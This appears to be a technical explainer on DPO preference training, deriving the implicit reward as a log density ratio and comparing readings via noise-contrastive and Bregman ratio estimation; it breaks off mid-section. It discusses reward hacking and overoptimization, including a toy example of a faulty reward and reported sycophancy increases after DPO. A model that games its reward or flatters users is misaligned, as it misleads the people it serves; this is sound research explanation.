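# Implicit rewards as density ratios, and what that means for reward hacking

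## Preference training, the implicit reward and reward hacking

A language model is first trained to predict text. In preference training, a later stage, developers adjust the model toward responses that people judge better than the alternatives. For some years the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a second network to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which drops the scoring network and trains the language model directly on people's comparisons of responses.

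DPO still gives each response a score, which is the logarithm of a density ratio. The ratio is the probability that the trained model gives the response, divided by the probability that a frozen reference model gives it. Statisticians have long studied how to estimate density ratios from samples and when the estimates fail. Models trained with DPO also fail, in ways that seem similar to the failures of the older preference-training method. For instance, they become wordy, and past some point more training makes them worse. The question is how much of this the theory of density-ratio estimation explains.

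In 2026, DPO is used mainly in open models, as one of several training stages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) was trained with DPO on 245,898 fixed pairs and then on freshly generated ones. In *Limite 1B* (2026), Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues ran one epoch of DPO after distillation from a larger model and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI also offers DPO as a fine-tuning service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used for some of its experiments. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert says DPO can produce a good model but not the best one.

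### From comparisons to a reward

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the classic setup, the model itself writes both responses and a person picks the better one, since picking is often easier than writing a good answer. Now another model often picks instead. For the Arabic-centred models in *Jais 2* (2026), developers used a frontier model as the judge and collected more than 200,000 pairs. For Limite 1B, Prignano and colleagues took pairs from a public dataset in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one, so nobody compared the two responses.

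To turn comparisons into scores, DPO and the older pipeline both usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

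When two responses to a prompt have equal rewards, each is predicted to win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is predicted to win 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is predicted to win 88% of the time. These predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero is on the reward scale.

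The classic pipeline fits an explicit reward model to these data. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, and developers train it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. Then they turn to the language model, now in the role of a policy, meaning a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. They train it to maximize

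$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained on a certain kind of response, and its scores may be very unreliable for responses far from those.

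### The optimal policy

This maximization has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work, going back to a 2007 paper on control, and it takes only a few lines. Divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns it into something to minimize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, it can move into the denominator. That leaves the average log of $\pi$ over $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, which would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values do not sum to 1. They sum to

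$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So divide the denominator by $Z(x)$ and make up for it outside. The quantity to minimize becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, with

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and $\beta$, so the choice of policy doesn't affect it. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

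### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. The reweighted values are $0.5$, $0.3e \approx 0.82$ and $0.2e^2 \approx 1.48$. They sum to $Z \approx 2.79$, so $\log Z \approx 1.03$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal policy | Density ratio | Log ratio |
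|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 2.65 | 0.97 |

A density ratio is the probability that one distribution gives an outcome divided by the probability that another gives it. The name comes from continuous distributions, where densities take the place of probabilities. Each ratio in the table is the optimal policy's probability divided by the reference model's. Weighted by the reference probabilities, the three ratios average to 1, because a policy can make one response more likely only by making others less likely. B's reward of 1 is higher than the reference model's average of 0.7, but its probability falls slightly because its reward is just below $\log Z$, the reward at which a response's probability stays the same.

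Averaging the last column under the optimal policy gives its KL divergence from the reference model, about 0.32 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The policy's average reward is 1.35, so the objective is 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03. The reference model scores 0.70. Always answering C would get the full reward of 2, but with a KL divergence of 1.61 nats, the objective would be only 0.39. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 puts less weight on the KL divergence, and the optimal policy then gives C a probability of 0.80.

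Real training moves the policy further than 0.32 nats from the reference model. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues ran the older method with KL targets from 3 to 12 nats. At 3 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about 20 times more likely than it was under the reference model, and at 12 nats it is more than 160,000 times more likely.

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives non-zero probability. Both distributions in the table have the support {A, B, C}. Suppose there were a fourth response, D, with a reward of 100 and a reference probability of zero. The optimal policy would never produce D, because its probability for D is a multiple of the reference probability. A policy that did produce D would have an infinite density ratio there and an infinite KL divergence, so *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues,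 2025) sets the DPO objective to minus infinity for such a policy. Actual language models give nearly any string of tokens some tiny probability, so the supports match in theory, but the preference data may not contain such strings.

### Reading the reward back out of the policy

With three responses $Z$ is a sum of three terms. For a language model it runs over every possible text, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 already allow about $10^{470}$ of them. Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ that way, so the classic pipeline approaches it by reinforcement learning instead. What Rafailov and colleagues did was turn the formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

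$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In every row of the table, the reward is indeed the log ratio plus 1.03. This constant is the intractable term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so the term cancels within a pair. C's log ratio exceeds A's by 0.97 − (−1.03) = 2, which equals the difference in their rewards, so we can compute the 88% chance that C beats A without knowing $Z$.

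Now put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$. Its log ratio to the reference model, times $\beta$, is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Making the observed choices as likely as possible under this reward gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

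The loss is logistic regression on the difference between two implicit rewards. Each pair requires four numbers, the log-probability of each response under each model, and each log-probability is a sum over the response's tokens. Other methods, including IPO and SLiC, keep the same difference but replace the logistic loss with another function of it. The term "direct preference training" covers all of these methods.

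A training step on a pair pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. Pairs that the implicit reward already orders correctly by a wide margin get almost no weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate. Even with the weighting, the loss depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards. Lambert points out that this margin can widen while the probability of the chosen response falls, provided that of the rejected response falls faster.

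Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be shifted by a constant for each prompt so that it equals $\beta$ times the log ratio of some policy to the reference model. The shifted reward predicts the same comparisons and leads to the same optimal policy. For example, the rewards 0, 1, 2 become −1.03, −0.03, 0.97. Conversely, every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. The proof concerns which rewards the formula can express, and it allows the policy to be any distribution. How well a particular network recovers the right reward from a finite set of preference pairs is an empirical and statistical question.

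Early evidence favored DPO. In a test with film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, DPO earned more reward at every KL divergence than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO had access to that classifier. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. These models had at most 6 billion parameters. In a dialogue task, DPO's win rate also fell slightly as training went on, and Rafailov and colleagues asked at the end of their paper whether this was reward overoptimization.

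### Reward hacking without a separate reward

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a measured reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true objective $r^*$, which is what developers want, from the proxy $\tilde r$ that training uses instead. Hacking is then a shift of probability toward responses that score high on $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ gets worse. Over a training run, this appears as overoptimization, where true quality falls while the training objective, or the distance from the reference model, keeps rising.

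Measured reward can rise while true reward falls even with only three responses. Suppose a faulty reward model scores A and C correctly but gives B a 3 instead of a 1. The reference model then has an average measured reward of 1.30 and an average true reward of 0.70. The optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ raises these to 2.63 and 1.12. Reducing $\beta$ to one third lets the policy move further from the reference model. The measured reward then rises to 2.97, but the true reward falls to 1.03, which is still above the reference model's 0.70. At that point the overrated B has 97% of the probability and C, the best response, has 3%.

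This account is hard to apply to DPO, because DPO training does not maximize a separate reward. Using the implicit reward as $\tilde r$ does not help, because its average over the policy's own responses is, by definition, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. An increase would only show that the policy had moved further from the reference. If we subtract the KL penalty, as in the RLHF objective, every policy scores exactly zero on its own implicit reward, regardless of quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for these methods, although they found the same decline in quality at high KL divergence.

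Quality is at least observable, so in direct preference training, overoptimization means that judged quality falls as training proceeds or as the policy moves further from the reference model. Huang and colleagues describe it in nearly the same way for both explicit and implicit rewards.

This defines the problem by its symptom, which has two drawbacks. First, the judge is usually another language model, which is itself a proxy. In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 with a simple prompt preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Second, a falling win rate doesn't show whether the cause is overoptimization or ordinary overfitting. Huang and colleagues distinguish the two on the ground that overoptimization is counterfactual, meaning that the data don't cover all the responses the policy could give and so can't be used to check how good the missing ones are.

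Reward hacking is used here in the narrower sense that the policy has moved toward a trait that the pairs happened to favour but developers did not want. Sycophancy, agreeing with users whatever the merits, is one possible example. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3 more than doubled after the DPO stage, and the increase persisted through the subsequent reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs labelled by a fixed heuristic.

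## Which density ratio preference training estimates

The implicit reward compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference model's. Developers have both models, so they can compute the ratio of the two probabilities exactly. Training uses preference pairs to estimate a different quantity, and papers on DPO disagree about which one. Some say it is the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model, others the odds that one response beats another, and others the density of chosen responses divided by the density of rejected ones. These ratios take different values on the same data, so a statistical result about one may not hold for another.

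### The ideal ratio

The unknown quantity is the ideal ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the true reward.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimal policy gives C 2.65 times its reference probability of 0.2. Suppose training ends with a policy that gives C a probability of 0.28. This policy's ratio is exactly 1.4, which is a poor estimate of the optimal policy's ratio of 2.65.

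Ratio estimation usually starts from samples of both distributions. Here developers can draw as many samples as they want from the reference model, but they have none from $\pi^*$. If they did, they could train on those samples directly. The evidence about $\pi^*$ has to come from the preference pairs.

### A pair and its mirror image

Suppose a model $\mu$ writes two responses to a prompt independently, and a judge picks one of them with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The model $\mu$ may or may not be the reference model. A pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected can arise in two ways, since $a$ may be the first response or the second. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, its probability is

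$$q(a,b) = 2\,\mu(a)\,\mu(b)\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

The same pair with the labels swapped has probability $q(b,a) = 2\,\mu(b)\,\mu(a)\,\sigma(r(b)-r(a))$. In the quotient of the two, the sampling probabilities cancel. What remains is $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z)$ with $z = r(a)-r(b)$, and since $\sigma(-z) = e^{-z}\sigma(z)$, this equals $e^z$:

$$\frac{q(a,b)}{q(b,a)} = e^{\,r(a)-r(b)}$$

In the earlier three-response example, with the reference model as $\mu$, about 1,762 of 10,000 pairs have C chosen over A and 238 have A chosen over C. The ratio of these counts is 7.4, and its log is 2, the difference between the rewards of C and A. If $\mu$ produced C less often, both counts would fall by the same factor and the ratio would not change.

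DPO fits the log of this ratio because minimizing its loss is equivalent to training a logistic regression on a dataset that contains every pair twice, once in the order (chosen, rejected) with class label 1 and once in reverse order with class label 0. The regression gives each ordered pair a score $s(a,b)$. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(s(a,b))$ on the original pair and $-\log(1-\sigma(s(b,a)))$ on the reversed copy. DPO's score is the difference between two implicit rewards, so it changes sign when the order is reversed. Since $1-\sigma(-s)=\sigma(s)$, the two losses are equal, and their sum is twice the DPO loss.

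Logistic regression recovers the log of the ratio between two class densities when the classes are equal in size, data is unlimited and the score is flexible enough. Here that log ratio is $r(a)-r(b)$, so at the optimum the difference between two responses' implicit rewards equals the difference between their true rewards. These differences determine the policy's log ratios up to one constant per prompt, and requiring the policy's probabilities to sum to 1 fixes that constant. Estimating the odds within pairs therefore also estimates $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, provided the comparisons reach every response.

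Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, put the result in a form that contains neither the reward nor $Z$. Their Proposition 1 holds for the policy $\pi^*$ that minimizes the DPO loss:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The proof starts from the optimum, where $P(a \succ b)$ is the logistic function of the difference between the implicit rewards of $a$ and $b$. The odds $P/(1-P)$ are then the exponential of that difference. This equals the policy's ratio of $a$ to $b$ divided by the reference model's ratio, with the whole quotient raised to the power $\beta$. Taking the $1/\beta$ power and rearranging gives the formula. For C and A with $\beta = 1$, it gives $0.4 \times 7.39 = 2.96$, which matches the optimal policy's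 ratio, $0.529/0.179$. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, builds on the same reading of DPO as ratio estimation by logistic regression.

The exponent $1/\beta$ makes the policy very sensitive to errors in the estimated odds. If $a$ beats $b$ 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5. At $\beta = 0.1$ the formula raises them to the tenth power, so the optimal policy favors $a$ over $b$ 58 times as strongly as the reference model does. If the win rate were wrongly estimated as 65%, the factor would be almost 490, more than eight times too large.

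Such errors are hard to avoid because real datasets almost never contain the same two long texts twice, let alone in both orders, so the network has to estimate the odds for each pair from similar pairs.

### Chosen and rejected responses as distributions

Several papers instead treat the chosen responses as samples from one distribution and the rejected responses as samples from another. Both distributions follow from $q(a,b)$. Summing over every possible rejected response $b$ gives the density of chosen responses:

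$$p^+(a) = 2\,\mu(a)\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\mu}\big[\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)\big] = 2\,\mu(a)\,w(a)$$

Here $w(a)$ is the average win rate of $a$ against a response from $\mu$. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so $p^+/\mu$ cannot exceed 2. The density of rejected responses is $p^-(a) = 2\mu(a)(1-w(a))$, and the two densities add up to $2\mu$. With the reference model as $\mu$ and $\beta = 1$, the example gives these values:

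| | A | B | C | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Optimal policy $\pi^*$ | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | |
| Chosen responses $p^+$ | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 | |
| Rejected responses $p^-$ | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.10 | |
| $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| $\log(p^+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | −0.34 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| $\log(p^+/p^-)$ | −0.60 | 0.28 | 1.15 | 1.75 |

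C is the best response, but A is the most common among the chosen responses because the reference model writes it so often. A policy that imitated the chosen responses perfectly would give C a probability of only 0.30. It would also stay close to the reference model, because it could at most double any response's probability, which limits the KL divergence to $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The RLHF runs described earlier had targets of 3 to 12 nats. Policies that far from the reference model are not imitating the chosen responses, because they give some responses far more probability than the chosen set does.

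In the last row of the table, C and A differ by 1.75, while their true rewards differ by 2. The log of $p^+/p^-$ is the log-odds of a response's average win rate. C wins 76% of its comparisons and A wins 35%, counting a comparison with an identical response as half a win. Against one fixed opponent, the log-odds of winning would rise one for one with the reward. Averaging the win rate over opponents of different quality makes the log-odds rise more slowly, so the gap between two responses can never exceed their true difference in reward. The gap shrinks more when the rewards are further apart. With rewards of 0, 5 and 10, the same calculation gives a gap between C and A of only 3.3 instead of 10.

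Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) prove in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that, in ranked lists of responses, a response with higher utility never has a lower ratio of this kind, provided the rank weights meet a certain condition. They assume that the candidates come independently from one distribution, $\mu$, and that the ranking contains no mistakes. For lists of two, their density of preferred responses is $2\mu(y)F(y)$, where $F(y)$ is the share of responses that $y$ beats. The resulting ratio, $F/(1-F)$, depends only on that share, not on how much better $y$ is than the responses it beats.

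The compression disappears if a judge rates each response alone, because there are no opponents to average over. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on flow models, assumes that a judge accepts a sample with a probability that is a logistic function of its reward. The log density ratio of accepted to rejected samples then equals the reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. The paper adds that fixed preference data may only approximate the distributions of accepted and rejected samples.

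Some training methods are designed to learn $p^+$. According to *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), Higuchi and Suzuki's direct density ratio optimization fits the ratio $p^-/p^+$ with the policy in place of $p^+$. It assumes that the reference model is a fixed mixture of the preferred and non-preferred distributions. If the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, this assumption holds exactly, with equal weights, since $p^+ + p^- = 2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy then converges to $p^+$ as the number of samples grows. In the example, this limit would be the distribution 0.35, 0.34, 0.30, and more data would not change it.

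Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, also aim to imitate the chosen responses, using the ratio $p^+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Estimating this ratio requires samples from the reference model, and they use the rejected responses as those samples. But if the reference model wrote both responses, the rejected ones follow $p^-$, which in the example gives A a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.50 and C half the probability it should have. Pooling the chosen and rejected responses would give the right distribution. Xiao and colleagues mention that option but use only the rejected responses because they want to make those less likely, and they report that this choice works well in practice.

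The substitution changes the loss's target from $p^+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $p^+/p^-$. In the example, no policy's ratio to the reference model can match $p^+/p^-$ exactly, because that ratio must average 1 when weighted by the reference probabilities, and $p^+/p^-$ averages 1.30.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Most of these readings borrow from a method in statistics that learns a distribution by telling its samples apart from others. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, introduced it for models that give each outcome a score proportional to its probability but whose normalizing constant nobody can compute. Maximum likelihood can't treat that constant as one more parameter to fit, because scaling all the scores up would raise the likelihood without limit. The longer account in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications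 to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), by the same two researchers, turns the problem into classification:

1. Collect data points from the unknown distribution $p_d$.
2. Generate noise points from a known distribution $p_n$, with $\nu$ noise points for each data point.
3. Mix the two sets and label each point as data or noise.
4. For a model $p_m$, set the predicted probability that a point $u$ is data to $p_m(u)/(p_m(u)+\nu p_n(u))$. Its log-odds are $\log p_m(u) - \log p_n(u) - \log \nu$.
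5. Fit the model by logistic regression on the labels, with the normalizing constant as an ordinary parameter.

The best prediction for a point is the share of its appearances that come from the data, which is $p_d/(p_d+\nu p_n)$. Fitting that share makes $p_m$ equal to $p_d$. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that this is the only optimum with infinite data and an unrestricted model, provided that $p_n$ is nonzero wherever $p_d$ is. The fitted density then sums to 1 without being constrained to. The classifier gives no information about the shape of the data where there is no noise, for example if the data are all positive numbers and the noise points are all negative.

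Suppose the data were responses from $\pi^*$ and the noise an equal number of responses from the reference model. C would appear with probability 0.53 as data and 0.20 as noise, so the classifier should assign it a 73% probability of being data. The log-odds are $\log(0.53/0.20) = 0.97$ for C and −1.03 for A. These equal the ideal log ratios in the table, with no undetermined additive constant.

The word "noise" is a little misleading. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) points out that the noise can have structure and reflect what is already known about the data. A simple choice is to fit a preliminary model to the data and use its samples. The closer the noise is to the data, the more the classifier has to learn in order to separate them. Noise that differs greatly makes the task too easy, which causes problems discussed in a later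 section. The paper also notes that learning the ratio requires only samples from the two distributions, while recovering $p_d$ from the ratio requires the density of the noise. When the noise comes from a reference model, developers can both sample from it and compute its probabilities.

In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) apply the method to language models. The task is to pick out the one response from $\pi^*$ (the data) in a set of $K$, where the other $K-1$ come from the pretrained model (the noise). Since nobody can sample from $\pi^*$, they take all $K$ responses from datasets with numerical rewards and give each response a share of the label that grows exponentially with its reward. With two responses, the loss becomes the DPO loss in the limit where the whole label goes to the response with the higher reward.

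Chen, He and colleagues also propose a version that classifies one response at a time and targets each log ratio itself. The DPO loss constrains only the differences between log ratios, which they blame for the fall in the probability of chosen responses during training. Because probabilities must sum to 1, correct differences across all possible responses would also determine the log ratios themselves, but a dataset contains very few of those responses.

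*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats the chosen response as a sample from $\pi^*$ and the rejected ones as noise from a proposal distribution $\mu$, which helps estimate a normalizing constant. With a single noise sample, the loss is again the DPO loss. It fits $\pi^*$ with a distribution proportional to $\mu\,(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\beta$, which is the policy itself when $\mu$ is the reference model and $\beta = 1$, but not in general.

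Real chosen responses are not samples from $\pi^*$. In the example, A makes up 35% of them but only 18% of the optimal policy's output. Yet at $\beta = 1$ the false assumption does no harm to DPO. If one response in a pair comes from $\pi^*$ and the other from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the odds that $a$ is the one from $\pi^*$ are

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}{\pi^*(b)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} = e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

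At $\beta = 1$ these are the odds with which a Bradley-Terry judge would choose $a$. The two ways of making pairs produce them at different frequencies, but the odds for any given pair are the same, and the pairwise loss fits only the odds. At other values of $\beta$ the two methods give different odds. With $\beta = 0.5$, pairs made from $\pi^*$ and the reference model would lead DPO to a policy whose log ratios are spread twice as widely as the ideal ones.

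A variant of noise-contrastive estimation is closer to how preference data arise. Ceylan and Gutmann (2018), in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, generate each noise point from a particular data point and keep the two together. The classifier then has to tell pairs in the order (data, noise) from pairs in the order (noise, data). The normalizing constant cancels, as $Z$ does in DPO, and the score that minimizes the loss is

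$$\log\frac{p_d(a)\,p_c(b \mid a)}{p_d(b)\,p_c(a \mid b)}$$

where $p_c$ is the distribution that generates noise from data. In DPO the chosen response is the data, and the rejected response that came with it is the noise. The numerator is then $q(a,b)$, and the whole expression is the log ratio between a pair and its mirror image.

Ceylan and Gutmann choose $p_c$ themselves, so they can account for its part in the score and recover $\log p_d$. In preference data, $p_c$ depends on the judge and the sampling model, and the DPO loss doesn't correct for it, so DPO recovers reward differences instead of the density of chosen responses. For C and A, the reward difference is 2, while $\log p^+(C) - \log p^+(A)$ is −0.15.

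### Where the pairs came from

Each reading gives the roles of data and noise to different things, and each needs something different from the pairs:

| Reading | Data | Noise | Log ratio at the optimum | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy against reference (Chen, He and colleagues) | Response from $\pi^*$ | Response from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | Samples from $\pi^*$, or known rewards to reweight with |
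| Pair against mirror image (Kim and colleagues) | Pair as labelled | Same pair, swapped | $r(a)-r(b)$ | Bradley-Terry labels that depend only on the two texts |
| Chosen against reference (Xiao and colleagues) | Chosen response | Rejected response | $\log(p^+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | Rejected responses distributed like the reference model's output |
| Chosen against rejected (Haldar and colleagues) | Chosen response | Rejected response | $\log(p^+/p^-)$ | Both responses from one distribution, if the ranking is to be right |

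The mirror-image reading makes the weakest assumptions about how responses are sampled. Two different models can write the two responses, or a person can write one of them. If the sources are $P$ and $Q$, the factor in front of the logistic function becomes $P(a)Q(b)+P(b)Q(a)$, which is symmetric in $a$ and $b$ and so still cancels. DPO can therefore have the right target even if the reference model wrote none of the responses. The source of the pairs still determines which comparisons are common, and so where the estimate is precise. Kim and colleagues assume in their proofs that every response has a positive probability, which they justify partly by the practice of sampling pairs from the reference model.

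Rafailov and colleagues recommend that practice too. For public datasets whose original model is unavailable, they first train a reference model on the chosen responses, to bring it closer to the data. That model approximates $p^+$ instead of $\mu$, so the preferences count twice, once in the reference model and once in the reward. This changes the optimal policy even though the rewards stay the same. In the example, using $p^+$ as the reference model raises the optimal policy's probability of C from 0.53 to 0.64.

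What the mirror-image reading can't tolerate is a label that depends on who wrote the response. Suppose the chosen response always comes from $P$ and the rejected one always from $Q$. The ratio between a pair and its mirror image is then $P(a)Q(b)/(P(b)Q(a))$, and at the optimum the implicit reward is $\log(P/Q)$ plus a constant. The policy becomes

$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

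Xiao and colleagues present DPO as imitation of the chosen responses, using the case of this formula where $Q$ is the reference model. The policy then equals $P$ when $\beta = 1$. It overshoots $P$ when $\beta = 0.1$, because the formula raises the ratio of $P$ to the reference model to the tenth power.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) considers the opposite arrangement, in which the chosen responses are samples from the reference model. DPO can still reach $\pi^*$, but only if the rejected responses are distributed in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^*)^\beta$. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the rejected responses would have to be 78% A, 17% B and 4% C.

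In the training data for Limite 1B, described earlier, the label also depends on the source, because a large model wrote every chosen response and a small model wrote every rejected one. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, the implicit reward learned from such pairs is the log ratio of the large model's density to the small model's. Correct answers raise this reward if the large model gives them more often than the small one. Any habit of length, layout or phrasing that is more common in the large model's text also raises it, whether or not anyone would prefer that habit.

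## Loss functions for estimating the ratio

DPO fits the odds within pairs by logistic regression. Statisticians have other losses for estimating a density ratio from samples, and researchers have adapted several of them for preference training. Some of these methods keep DPO's target and change only how much each pair counts, while others target the density of the chosen responses. This distinction matters for reward hacking because, with enough data and a flexible enough model, only a change of target would change the final policy.

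### Measuring the error in a ratio

In 2012 Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori brought the main estimators into one framework, which Kim and colleagues later applied to preference data. It starts from a strictly convex function $h$. Let $R^*$ be the true ratio at some point, meaning the numerator density divided by the denominator density, and let $R$ be the estimate. The error at that point is

$$B_h(R^* \,\|\, R) = h(R^*) - h(R) - h'(R)\,(R^* - R)$$

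Geometrically, the error is the height of $h$ at $R^*$ above its tangent at the estimate $R$. A strictly convex curve touches each tangent at only one point, so the error is zero only when $R = R^*$. Averaging the error over the denominator distribution gives the Bregman divergence between the true ratio and the estimate.

Nobody knows $R^*$, but the fit doesn't require it. The term $h(R^*)$ is the same for every estimate, so it can't affect which one is best. The only other term with $R^*$ in it is $h'(R)R^*$, and averaging that over the denominator distribution gives the same result as averaging $h'(R)$ over the numerator distribution. This leaves a loss that needs only samples from the two distributions:

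$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{denominator}}\big[h'(R)R - h(R)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{numerator}}\big[h'(R)\big]$$

Different choices of $h$ give the familiar estimators in the table, including KLIEP (the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure) and least-squares importance fitting. The last three columns give the pointwise error for some wrong estimates.

| Method | $h(R)$ | True 2, estimate 1 | True 2, estimate 4 | True 100, estimate 50 |
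|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | $R\log R-(1+R)\log(1+R)$ | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| KLIEP | $R\log R-R$ | 0.39 | 0.61 | 19.3 |
| Least squares | $(R-1)^2$ | 1 | 4 | 2,500 |

Each of the three estimates is wrong by a factor of two. Logistic regression penalizes them almost equally. Least squares penalizes each by $(R^*-R)^2$, so a few places with very large ratios can dominate the fit.

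### The same target with different weights

Kim and colleagues apply this framework to the ratio between a pair and its mirror image, and call the result Bregman preference optimization (BPO). Let $m$ be the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The model's estimate is $R = e^{-m}$, and the true ratio is the odds that the judge would have chosen the other response. Samples from the numerator distribution come free, because swapping the labels of a pair produces one. Swapping also turns $R$ into $1/R$, so the loss on a pair becomes

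$$h'(R)R - h(R) - h'(1/R)$$

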